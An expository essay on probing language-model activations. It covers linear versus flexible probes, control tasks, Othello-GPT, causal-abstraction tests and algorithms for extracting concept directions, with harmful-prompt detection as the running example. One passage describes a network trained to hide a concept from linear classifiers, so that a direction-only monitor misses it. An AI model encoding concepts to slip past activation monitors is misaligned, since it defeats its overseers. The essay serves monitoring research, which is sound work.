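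For a linear classifier, ranking the inputs by how much changing each one would lower the score is enough to find the smallest change that reverses a positive decision. With weights (4, −3, 2, 1) and threshold 3, the input (1, 0, 1, 1) scores 7. Changing its four values one at a time would lower the score by 4, 3, 2 and 1. The largest of these changes brings the score down to 3, which still meets the threshold, but the two largest together bring it to 0, so the smallest change that reverses the decision involves two inputs. The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the fewest input values that guarantee the decision. If x₁ stays at 1 and x₂ at 0, the score is at least 4, so these two values are sufficient, while no single value is.

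For neural networks, the same questions are intractable in the worst case. In the table below, coNP-complete problems are as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, and Σ₂ᵖ is the level of the polynomial hierarchy above NP. #P-complete problems are as hard as counting a formula's solutions.

| Question about a decision | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse it? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
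| Do these particular values guarantee it? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k values that guarantees it? | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some values fixed, how many inputs are positive? | #P-complete, but easy to approximate | #P-complete, and hard to approximate |

Even with a single hidden layer, finding out whether any input makes a network output zero can be as hard as solving 3-SAT. Suppose the inputs are the true/false variables of a 3-SAT formula, and give each clause one hidden unit that computes max(0, 1 − the number of true literals in the clause). The unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, so if the network outputs the sum of the units, it counts the false clauses. The output is therefore zero exactly when the input satisfies the formula. An MLP probe of width 256 can encode a formula with 256 clauses.

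A similar argument applies to polynomials, which Barceló and colleagues did not study. For inputs of 0 and 1, the sum of xᵢ + xⱼ − 2xᵢxⱼ over the edges of a graph counts the edges that join a 0 to a 1. Deciding whether any input brings this quadratic above a given threshold is the max-cut problem, which is NP-complete. A kernel machine with the kernel (x·x′)² also computes a quadratic, so the same question is no easier to answer for it.

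These results make precise one sense in which linear models are easier to interpret, but the ranking of models depends on the question. The counting question is easy for decision trees, which many people consider the most readable classifiers, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for a tree and takes polynomial time for a linear classifier. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that deeper networks are harder to explain. Under a standard type of assumption, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, but this result doesn't distinguish between MLP probes with one hidden layer and those with two.

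All these results concern the worst case and assume inputs of 0s and 1s, whereas activations are real numbers, so the explanations for a particular trained probe may be easy to compute. Barceló and colleagues also don't claim that their measure captures what people mean by interpretability. If we round each activation to "high" or "low", a computer could quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a linear probe's decision, but that reason might be a list of several hundred neurons that nobody knows how to describe.

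## Does a flexible detector's success show that the model represents the concept?

Suppose a polynomial or a small neural network detects harmful prompts almost perfectly from a language model's activations. It is tempting to conclude that the model represents harmfulness, but that could mean three different things:

- The concept is computable from the activations: some function of the activation vector gives the right label.
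- The model encodes the concept along a direction: some halfspace gives the right label.
- The model uses the concept: changing the relevant part of the activations changes the output accordingly.

A flexible detector's success shows only that the concept can be computed from the activations, which is nearly always true. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derived this from the assumption that a model never produces the same activations for two different inputs. A detector with unlimited data and computation could then recover the text from the activations and label the text. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the concept as the text does. This is true whatever the model has learned, even if its weights are random, as long as different inputs still give different activations.

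### What an error rate proves about the best halfspace

Let e be a detector's error rate. If the detector is a linear probe, it is itself a halfspace, and OPT is the lowest error of any halfspace, so

OPT ≤ e.

This holds no matter how the probe was trained or how the data are distributed. An auditor who tests the probe on 10,000 fresh prompts can estimate e to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence.

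The output of an improper learner need not be a halfspace, so its error puts no upper limit on OPT. If the learner meets the agnostic guarantee, then e ≤ OPT + ε, which we can rearrange as

OPT ≥ e − ε.

When e is large, this lower bound on OPT rules out a direction with low error. If e is smaller than ε, the bound is negative and tells us nothing, since an error rate can't be below zero. The table shows what follows when ε is 5%, ignoring sampling error and the small chance that a learner misses its guarantee.

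| Detector | Error | What follows about OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, trained by any method | 3% | At most 3% |
| Linear probe, trained by any method | 30% | At most 30% |
| Polynomial, from a learner that meets the guarantee | 3% | Nothing |
| Polynomial, from a learner that meets the guarantee | 30% | At least 25% |
| Linear probe, from a learner that meets the guarantee | 30% | Between 25% and 30% |
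| MLP probe, with no guarantee | 3% or 30% | Nothing |

So a flexible detector cannot establish a good direction, and it can rule one out only if the learner's guarantee holds for the data.

### When the detector does the computing

Suppose a model has one direction for whether a prompt is in French and another for whether it is about medicine. The coordinates along these directions, x₁ and x₂, are close to 1 for yes and close to −1 for no, so the prompts form four small clusters, which we assume have the same size and shape. Let the concept be the exclusive-or of the two features, which is true when exactly one of them is. As in the earlier four-point example, the quadratic detector sign(−x₁x₂) makes no errors, while the best halfspace misclassifies 25% of the prompts.

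The 25% minimum error holds for whole clusters as well as for single points. The two cluster centers where the concept is present, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), have their midpoint at the origin, and so do the two where it is absent. A halfspace that classified all four correctly would therefore have to both contain the origin and exclude it. The same argument applies to any four points made by shifting all the centers by the same amount. The clusters consist entirely of such groups of four, and every halfspace gets at least one point in each group wrong, so it gets at least a quarter of all points wrong. The halfspace x₂ − x₁ > 1 gets exactly a quarter wrong, because it misses only the French prompts that are not about medicine.

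Now let the concept be "in French". A quadratic detector can again be perfect, since quadratics include linear functions such as x₁, but OPT is now zero. An auditor who knows only that a quadratic made no errors cannot tell which case holds. In the exclusive-or case, the detector multiplies the two features, and the model itself may never combine them.

The more a detector can compute, the less its success reveals about the model. Two yes/no features define 16 possible concepts, counting "always" and "never". A quadratic can detect all 16, and a halfspace can detect 14, missing only the exclusive-or and its opposite. With four features, a polynomial of degree 4 can detect all 65,536 concepts, but a halfspace can detect only 1,882. A linear probe's success is therefore stronger evidence that the model computed the concept, but it isn't proof. For example, the halfspace x₁ + x₂ > 1 detects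 French prompts about medicine even if the model never combines those two features.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also trained probes on a control task with the same 45 labels, in which each distinct word is assigned a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be labeled a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

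| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The large MLP's 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo, because it can score nearly as high on labels unrelated to grammar. In another task, which was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP scored 92.3% on real grammar and 93.0% on a made-up rule. Dropout, a popular way to limit overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

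Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table that returns the label each word had in the training data. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favors probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorization is part of knowing a language.

Accuracy on the control task also depends on the activations, because a probe can only memorize a word's label if the activations make the word easy to recognize. When Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo, their linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that this is because word identity is easier to read from the first. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method on similar grounds. It reports that a probe based on prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random labels, which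 would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite.

A control task also has to fit the shortcuts a probe could take. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict whether inserting an activation vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. Random labels for words would do little to test for this, so they trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. All 50 real probes in their main analysis did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

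Selectivity can be high even when the detector, not the model, computes the concept, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. In the exclusive-or example, a quadratic in two activations would have high selectivity because it could not memorize random labels for thousands of words, but it would still be doing the computation. Control tasks can expose memorization, but not a short computation that works on every input.

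### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a real case of this. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small language model only on lists of moves from Othello games. Othello is a board game in which each move turns over some of the opponent's discs, so the color of a tile can change many times. The model was never given the board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal next moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

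Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while the best MLP probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The same kind of MLP probe was wrong at least 25% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the low error on the trained network did not come from the probe computing the board from the moves alone. They concluded that the model had a nonlinear representation of the board.

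In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda traced the problem to the choice of labels. The model plays both sides, and it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabeled the tiles as "mine", "yours" and "empty", and linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. The best MLP probe for black and white reached 98.7%.

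A disc is white if it is mine and I am playing white, or if it is yours and I am playing black. So its color is an exclusive-or of two simpler features, up to a swap of labels. The direction for "mine" indicates white on half of the moves and black on the other half, so a linear probe trained on all the moves can't use it to find the color. Such a probe can still recognize empty tiles, which make up about 53% of tiles. Guessing the color of the rest would give an error rate of about 23.5% over all tiles, close to the rate Li and colleagues measured. Nanda suspects that the MLP probe computed the exclusive-or of the two features itself.

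Nanda reports that, before this was known, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both papers, expected a truly nonlinear one.

A model can encode one concept along a direction without encoding a closely related concept that way. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron in a model of physics whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is nonlinear in the distance but linear in its square, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. Similarly, when an auditor's linear probe fails on "harmful", there might still be a good direction for a related concept that the auditor has not thought to label.

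### The objection to linear probes

Pimentel and colleagues argue in their paper on information that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one underestimates how much information the activations contain. The Othello-GPT results might suggest the opposite policy of keeping to linear probes and looking for better labels when the probes fail. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe reveals structure in the activations or has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues consider this a false choice, because a probe can learn the task from the activations only if the activations contain the necessary information.

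Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, add that a linear probe assumes the information is arranged in a particular way, and that this assumption may be false. They also show that a preference for simple probes leads to absurd results if nothing balances it. The simplest probes do best on one-hot vectors, which are all zeros except a single 1 that identifies the word. By that standard, a word's number in a dictionary would encode more grammar than the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. Pimentel and colleagues recommend reporting the best accuracy at each level of complexity instead of choosing one level.

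But a perfect probe would show how well the text determines the label and nothing about the model, because the activations contain as much information as the text. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence of using the most accurate probe. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a concept can be extracted, but they leave open how to define ease of extraction.

The objection that linear probing assumes what it is meant to show applies only when someone concludes from a probe's failure that the model doesn't represent the concept. That conclusion assumes the model would encode the concept linearly. If a linear probe succeeds, OPT is low whether or not models usually encode concepts linearly.

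A 2026 puzzle from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, shows how wrong that conclusion can be. The puzzle supplies a small network that takes a short text and outputs eight yes/no features, such as whether the text mentions a food or a country. On a hidden layer with 64 activations, linear probes for seven of the features score at least 0.995 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The linear probe for "country" scores 0.487, no better than chance, while an MLP probe scores 0.987.

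Relabeling in the manner of Othello-GPT doesn't help here. No AND, OR or exclusive-or of two other features matches "country" on more than 51% of texts. The network instead stores "country" on the direction for "food". The text mentions a food if its activation vector lies anywhere on the positive side of that direction, and a country if it lies close to the middle on either side, so that the positions along the direction carry both features:

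| Position along the "food" direction | Food | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Far out on the positive side | Yes | No |
| Slightly positive | Yes | Yes |
| Slightly negative | No | Yes |
| Far out on the negative side | No | No |

The square of the position detects "country" with a score of 0.976. No halfspace detects it well, because a single threshold cannot separate the middle from both ends. Yet the network uses this information, because everything it outputs passes through the layer and it identifies countries with more than 95% accuracy.

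Together, the linear probe's failure and the MLP probe's success showed that there was something to look for, though they did not reveal this arrangement. Researchers can also deliberately train a network to produce such encodings. In a variant of the network trained to hide "country" from a linear classifier, the linear probe scored 0.52 and the MLP probe 0.97. A monitor that checks only directions would miss a concept hidden this way.

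These are small networks designed to be difficult. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had shown that a nonlinear representation carries a variable the model uses. They do cite nonlinear encodings in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, where a vector's direction stores a symbol and its size stores the symbol's position.

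### Testing whether the model uses the concept

A probe shows only that activations correlate with a concept, so researchers test whether the model uses the concept by changing the activations and observing the output. Li and colleagues did this with their MLP probe, adjusting Othello-GPT's activations by gradient descent until the probe reported a different color for one tile. Nanda and colleagues instead added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.72 errors on average without intervention, 0.12 with the MLP method and 0.10 with the linear method. The model therefore does use its representation of the board, as Li and colleagues claimed, although they were wrong about how it encodes the board.

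A model can encode a concept without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the experiment with smaller models. A one-layer version made legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger models. But changing the encoded board along the probes' directions did not change the model's moves as it should have, though a four-layer version did respond.

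One way to make a probe better reflect what a model uses is to give it the same form as the component that reads the activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues proposed this as a general rule in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022). The rule justifies a linear probe on the last layer, where a language model computes its output from weighted sums of the activations, but other components require probes of other forms. They built a probe in the form of an attention head, the part of a model that combines information from different words. It extracted 28.0 of the 31.2 bits of information about a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT's activations, compared with 23 for a more restricted probe. But none of BERT's own attention heads produced a pattern that closely resembled the grammatical structure. The heads could extract the structure, but whether they do remains open, since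 several heads might each extract part of it.

Intervention looks like the way to settle such questions, but it runs into the same difficulty as probing if the method is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied a popular kind of test in which researchers propose an algorithm that a network might be following. For example, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with Kristi giving something to someone, and the network has to supply the name Juana. The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the giver is the person named first or second. The test has four steps:

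1. Train a reversible map that re-expresses the network's activations in new coordinates, and assign some of the coordinates to the variable.
2. Run the network on two sentences and copy those coordinates from one run into the other.
3. Convert the result back into ordinary activations and let the run continue.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give if its variable had changed in the same way.

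Researchers usually require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The theorem has four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, though it may be infinite.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- Some activation vector at each layer leads to each possible output.
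- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify the two inputs from their activations, compute what the algorithm would output, and produce activations that make the network give that output.

The theorem proves that such maps exist but not that training can find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. On a task about whether pairs of objects are the same, the most complex map scored over 80% with a small network whose weights were still random. For sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, they used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps scored nearly perfectly on untrained models of every size, though none of these models could do the task. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly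 at every stage of the model's training. Linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained model. Their scores followed the model's ability more closely, though they sometimes exceeded it.

A linear map may fail to capture what a network does, while an unrestricted map may match any algorithm to any network, and there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

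Testing on a different kind of input gives some protection. The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. An auditor could train a flexible detector on some topics or styles of harmful prompt and test it on others. This would expose a detector that had memorized features of the training prompts, but not one that computes an exclusive-or, since that computation works just as well on new topics.

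Geiger and colleagues go further, arguing that part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. A model's mistakes can therefore help to show what it represents. Suppose a model answers a disguised request for bomb-making instructions because it has classified the request as an ordinary chemistry question. A detector that reads this classification from the activations should make the same mistake. A flexible detector trained on the correct labels may instead work out the right answer from other information in the activations. It would then detect harmful prompts more accurately but be less useful for finding out what the model represents.

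## Can a single direction be recovered from a flexible detector?

An accurate polynomial can greatly narrow the search for a good halfspace, though it does not show that one exists. If the inputs are Gaussian, a learner can ignore every direction along which the best-fitting polynomial hardly changes and search for a halfspace among the rest. Diakonikolas and colleagues used this idea in 2021 to build the first proper agnostic learner for Gaussian data that improved on exhaustive search. Researchers now use the same mathematical tool to extract directions from language models, though activation vectors may not meet the theorem's assumptions.

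### The gradient matrix

The gradient ∇P(x) of a polynomial P is the list of its slopes at x, one for each activation. The gradient matrix is

M = E[∇P(x)∇P(x)ᵀ],

so its entry in row i and column j is the average product of the slopes for activations i and j. For any unit vector u, the number uᵀMu is the average squared slope of P in the direction u, which Diakonikolas and colleagues call the influence of P along u. The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the influence along it. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction along which P varies most.

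The score of a linear probe, w·x − t, has the same gradient w everywhere, so M = wwᵀ. Its only nonzero eigenvalue has eigenvector w, so M recovers the probe's own direction.

Now take P = 2x₁ + 0.5x₁x₂, with gradient (2 + 0.5x₂, 0.5x₁). If x₁ and x₂ are independent and standard normal, the average squares of the two slopes are 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 and 0.25, and their average product is zero. The eigenvalues are therefore 4.25 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, so x₁ has 17 times the influence. It is also the right direction to choose, because the halfspace x₁ ≥ 0 reproduces the detector almost exactly. Since P = x₁(2 + 0.5x₂), its sign is the sign of x₁ unless x₂ is below −4, which happens for about 3 inputs in 100,000.

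For P = x₁x₂, the gradient is (x₂, x₁) and M is the identity matrix, so every direction in the plane has an influence of 1. If the activation vector has 4,094 other entries, M still separates the plane from the rest, whose eigenvalues are zero, but it doesn't single out a direction within the plane. The choice of direction affects accuracy when the labels are the sign of x₁x₂, because no threshold on x₁ alone does better than chance, while the best halfspace, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.95, misclassifies 37.5% of inputs.

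A direction can be the only one that influences a detector and still not give a good halfspace. For example, P = x₁² − 0.455 is positive when |x₁| > 0.674. The eigenvalue for x₁ is 4 and all the others are zero, yet every threshold along x₁ gives an error of at least 25%. A learner therefore has to test halfspaces as well as find influential directions.

### From a polynomial to a halfspace

The learner of Diakonikolas and colleagues works as follows:

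1. Fit a polynomial P of degree C/ε⁴, for a large constant C, by minimizing the average squared difference between P(x) and the label.
2. Compute M and keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at least ε²/C. Let V be the subspace they span.
3. List halfspaces whose weight vectors lie in V, using a grid fine enough that every such halfspace nearly agrees with one on the list.
4. Test the whole list on fresh examples and return the halfspace with the fewest mistakes.

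The result is an ordinary linear probe, and the learner can throw the polynomial away.

To see why V must contain a good halfspace, suppose the best halfspace is 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ ≥ 0, but V contains only the x₁ direction because P hardly changes with x₂. If we replace x₂ with a random number z from a standard normal distribution, each value of z gives a halfspace x₁ ≥ −0.75z, whose weight vector lies in V. The average of these halfspaces is a smoothed version of the original that depends only on x₁. Let D be the original minus the smoothed version.

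If smoothing made the predictions noticeably worse, D would be correlated with the labels. P could not account for that correlation, because P hardly changes with x₂ while D averages to zero over x₂ for every value of x₁. But a polynomial Q of the same degree as P can approximate D, so adding a small multiple of Q to P would fit the labels better, and P would not have been the best fit. Smoothing therefore makes the predictions at most slightly worse. Since the smoothed version is an average of halfspaces in V, at least one of them predicts as well as the average.

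The proof is by contradiction. If every halfspace in V had a correlation with the labels at least ε below that of the best halfspace, some Q would have a correlation of at least ε/4 with P's errors. Adding εQ/36 to P would then lower the mean squared error by at least ε²/144. That is impossible for small ε, because step 1 brings P to within order ε³ of the best fit.

The argument guarantees a halfspace nearly as good as the best one, but not one with the same weight vector. The two directions can be further apart when OPT is larger. With Gaussian inputs, two halfspaces through the origin at an angle θ disagree on a fraction θ/180° of inputs. If the best one errs on 4% of inputs and the recovered one on 5%, they disagree on at most 9%, so the angle is at most about 16°. If they err on 30% and 31%, the bound rises to about 110°, and the recovered direction could have little to do with the best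 one.

The time the grid search takes depends on the dimension of V. The eigenvalues of M add up to at most the degree of P times the average of P², because the part of P with degree j contributes j times its own average square. For P = 2x₁ + 0.5x₁x₂, the contributions add up to 1 × 4 + 2 × 0.25 = 4.5, which matches the sum of the eigenvalues, 4.25 + 0.25. A polynomial fitted to labels of ±1 has an average square of at most 5, so the eigenvalues add up to at most 5C/ε⁴. The learner keeps only eigenvalues of at least ε²/C, so it keeps O(1/ε⁶) of them, however large d is. The fit takes time d^O(1/ε⁴) and the search takes time (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶).

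Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave a faster proper learner with a weaker guarantee. For any fixed γ > 0, it runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε and has error at most (1 + γ)·OPT + ε, where OPT is now the error of the best halfspace through the origin. If OPT is 4% and γ is 0.25, the error is at most 5% + ε. The learner first finds a rough halfspace whose error is within a constant factor of OPT. It then randomly discards points, mostly those far from the rough boundary, so that the remaining points are still Gaussian, and runs the main algorithm on them.

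### A cheaper fit and a smaller subspace

As in polynomial regression, the absolute error would need only degree 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴, but its slope changes abruptly where P(x) equals the label, and the argument about adding a little of Q requires a loss that changes smoothly. Tikhonov and Vasilyan use the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yP(x))), which changes smoothly and grows no faster than |P(x)|. Their learner chooses P to minimize

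E[log(1 + exp(−yP(x)))] + E[P(x)²]/128 + ν·tr(M^(1/2)),

where ν is of order ε^(3/2).

The last term, a penalty proportional to the sum of the square roots of M's eigenvalues, favors polynomials that vary along few directions. For example, eigenvalues of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give a sum of 2, while 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 4, although the total influence is the same. The penalty is convex, so the fit is still a convex problem.

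The penalty also limits the size of V. The zero polynomial has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, so the penalty on the fitted polynomial can't be noticeably larger than that. Each eigenvalue the learner keeps adds at least a constant times ε to the sum of square roots, so the learner keeps at most on the order of 1/(ν·ε), or 1/ε^2.5, of them.

The proper learner's total running time falls from d^O(1/ε⁴) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶) to d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5). Polynomial regression, the improper learner, runs in d^O(1/ε²) time and returns a polynomial threshold function. When ε is at least about 1/log d, the fit takes most of the time, and requiring a halfspace adds almost nothing to the running time. When ε is below about 1/log²d, the search for a halfspace takes most of the time, and the proper learner is somewhat slower than the improper one.

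The table shows how these step counts grow for d = 4,096. Each entry is the base-10 logarithm of the count, with every hidden constant set to 1.

| ε | Grid over all directions | Diakonikolas and colleagues | Tikhonov and Vasilyan | Polynomial regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,096 | 1 million | 361 | 361 |
| 0.05 | 5,329 | 83 million | 2,327 | 1,445 |
| 0.01 | 8,192 | 2 trillion | 200,000 | 36,124 |

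Nobody could run any of these computations. The more sophisticated methods are faster than a plain grid over all directions only when d is large compared with 1/ε, and at ε = 0.01 even polynomial regression is slower than the grid. Diakonikolas and colleagues prescribe the plain grid whenever 1/ε⁶ exceeds d, as it does in every row. Using the true constants makes the problem worse. With those in Tikhonov and Vasilyan's proof, the bound on the dimension of V at ε = 0.1 is above 7,000, which is more than the 4,096 dimensions of the original space.

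The complexity of any statistical query algorithm for this problem must grow exponentially in 1/ε, whatever the algorithm returns. If d is a fixed power of 1/ε, the lower bound d^Ω(1/ε²) becomes (1/ε)^Ω(1/ε²). Requiring these algorithms to return a halfspace can therefore raise the exponent from 1/ε² to at most 1/ε^2.5. Tikhonov and Vasilyan call only their algorithm's dependence on d essentially optimal.

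That lower bound applies to learners that receive random examples. Theorists have also studied proper learners that can query the label of any activation vector they choose. An auditor who relies on human annotators can't make such queries, because people can label a prompt but not an arbitrary list of 4,096 numbers. Queries would be possible if the aim were to imitate an existing detector, which can score any vector.

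### More than one direction

Tikhonov and Vasilyan extended the method to concepts that depend on several halfspaces. For a chosen K, the learner returns K halfspaces and a table with 2ᴷ entries that gives the answer for each combination of their outputs. Its error is within ε of the error of the best detector of this form. It runs in time d^O(K²·log(1/ε)/ε²) + (K/ε)^O(K³/ε^2.5). The only earlier method for K ≥ 2 was a search that took time exponential in d.

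With K = 2, such a detector can compute an exclusive-or. When the labels are the sign of x₁x₂, the halfspaces x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 with a four-entry table make no mistakes, and they are much easier to read than a dense quadratic polynomial. The two directions are also meaningful, because the concept's boundary is two hyperplanes, which determine the directions up to sign. The vectors in the polynomials of Oldfield and colleagues, by contrast, can differ between detectors that behave identically. An auditor whose linear probe had failed could look for two directions before giving up on directions.

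### Recursive Feature Machines

A Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) is a kernel machine that uses its own gradient matrix to adjust its measure of similarity. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* and other work on language models call the matrix the average gradient outer product. To find a concept's direction, researchers proceed as follows:

1. Fit a kernel machine f to labeled activation vectors by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the size of f.
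2. Average ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the training vectors to get M.
3. Change the kernel so that the distance between x and x′ is √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)), and fit f again.
4. After several rounds, take the top eigenvector of M as the concept's direction.

If M has the eigenvalues 4.25 and 0.25 from the example above, a difference of 1 in x₁ counts as a distance of 2.06, while the same difference in x₂ counts as 0.5. The next fit can therefore vary more easily along x₁. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) chooses the sign that makes scores along it correlate positively with the labels.

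Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied RFMs to language models in a study published in *Science* on February 19, 2026. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports that they looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, experts, moods, favorite places and personas. To find "conspiracy theorist", for example, they would train an RFM on the activations from 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 other prompts. Extracting and steering a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*.

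An earlier version of the study compared RFMs with linear detectors. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for each method using only its best layer. AgentHarm contains harmful requests to AI agents, ToxicChat contains toxic messages, and TruthGen contains truthful and untruthful answers.

| Test data | Language model | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.4 | 78.3 | 56.4 |
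| AgentHarm | Llama-3.3-70B | 85.0 | 66.9 | 73.1 |
| AgentHarm | Gemma-2-9B | 73.6 | 68.4 | 73.6 |
| ToxicChat | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.6 | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| ToxicChat | Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6 | 73.4 | 68.3 |
| ToxicChat | Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| TruthGen | Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| TruthGen | Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| TruthGen | Gemma-2-9B | 88.1 | 87.1 | 84.4 |

The RFM beat both linear methods in four of the nine comparisons, tied with one of them in a fifth, and lost the other four, including all three on ToxicChat. When the researchers combined all the layers, a detector that used only linear regression got the best ToxicChat score for Llama-3.3-70B, 75.4%.

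Linear regression and logistic regression both return a halfspace, but on AgentHarm with Llama-3.1-8B, linear regression scores 22 points higher. A low score from one linear probe is therefore weak evidence that no direction would do well.

### What the practice lacks

The theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues depends on Gaussian inputs. Without them, the top eigenvector of the gradient matrix can be the wrong direction. Suppose x₁ is close to 10 when a concept is present and close to −10 when it is absent, while x₂ is standard normal noise. The detector tanh(x₁) + 0.01x₂ is almost always right, because tanh rises from −1 to 1 between the two clusters. But nearly all of that rise happens between −3 and 3. Gaussian inputs would have covered that range, but there are no training vectors in it. At the training vectors, the influence along x₁ is about 10⁻¹⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ along x₂, so the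 top eigenvector is almost exactly the x₂ direction, which is useless for detecting the concept. This example is extreme, and a fitted kernel machine may well vary more gently between the clusters, but the method does not guarantee this.

M also has at most 200 nonzero eigenvalues when it is averaged over only 200 gradients. With d = 4,096, at least 3,896 eigenvalues are zero whatever the concept is, so these zeros are not evidence that the concept depends on only a few directions.

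Researchers who use RFMs usually take the top eigenvector and omit the final search. For a detector like x₁x₂, the top eigenvector could be any vector in the x₁x₂ plane, and if it were x₁, a threshold along it would do no better than chance. Searching the space spanned by a few eigenvectors would be feasible. In the three-dimensional space spanned by the top three eigenvectors, any split of the data by a halfspace can be matched by a plane through three data points, except possibly in how it classifies those three points. With 500 examples, there are about 20.7 million sets of three points, few enough for a computer to try them all.

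Without a guarantee, failing to find a good direction proves nothing about OPT. If a direction does detect the concept well, its error is still an upper bound on OPT, as with any linear probe. Researchers have to measure that error using the direction itself, because the kernel machine it came from may be much more accurate.

### Comparing ways to extract a direction

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) extracts directions with five methods: the mean difference, principal component analysis (PCA), linear regression, logistic regression and RFMs. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The other four all return the same direction, w, up to scale, if the inputs are standard normal, the labels follow a halfspace with weight vector w, and the data are unlimited. If they disagree on a real model,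 either the inputs or labels don't meet these conditions or there is too little data.

A concept can occupy both ends of a direction, as in the example where |x₁| > 0.674. The mean difference is then zero and neither form of regression finds x₁, but the gradient matrix of a good detector does. The gradient matrix should also find the direction in the BlueDot network, which stores "country" in the middle of its direction for "food". An RFM can therefore show where the information is in such cases.

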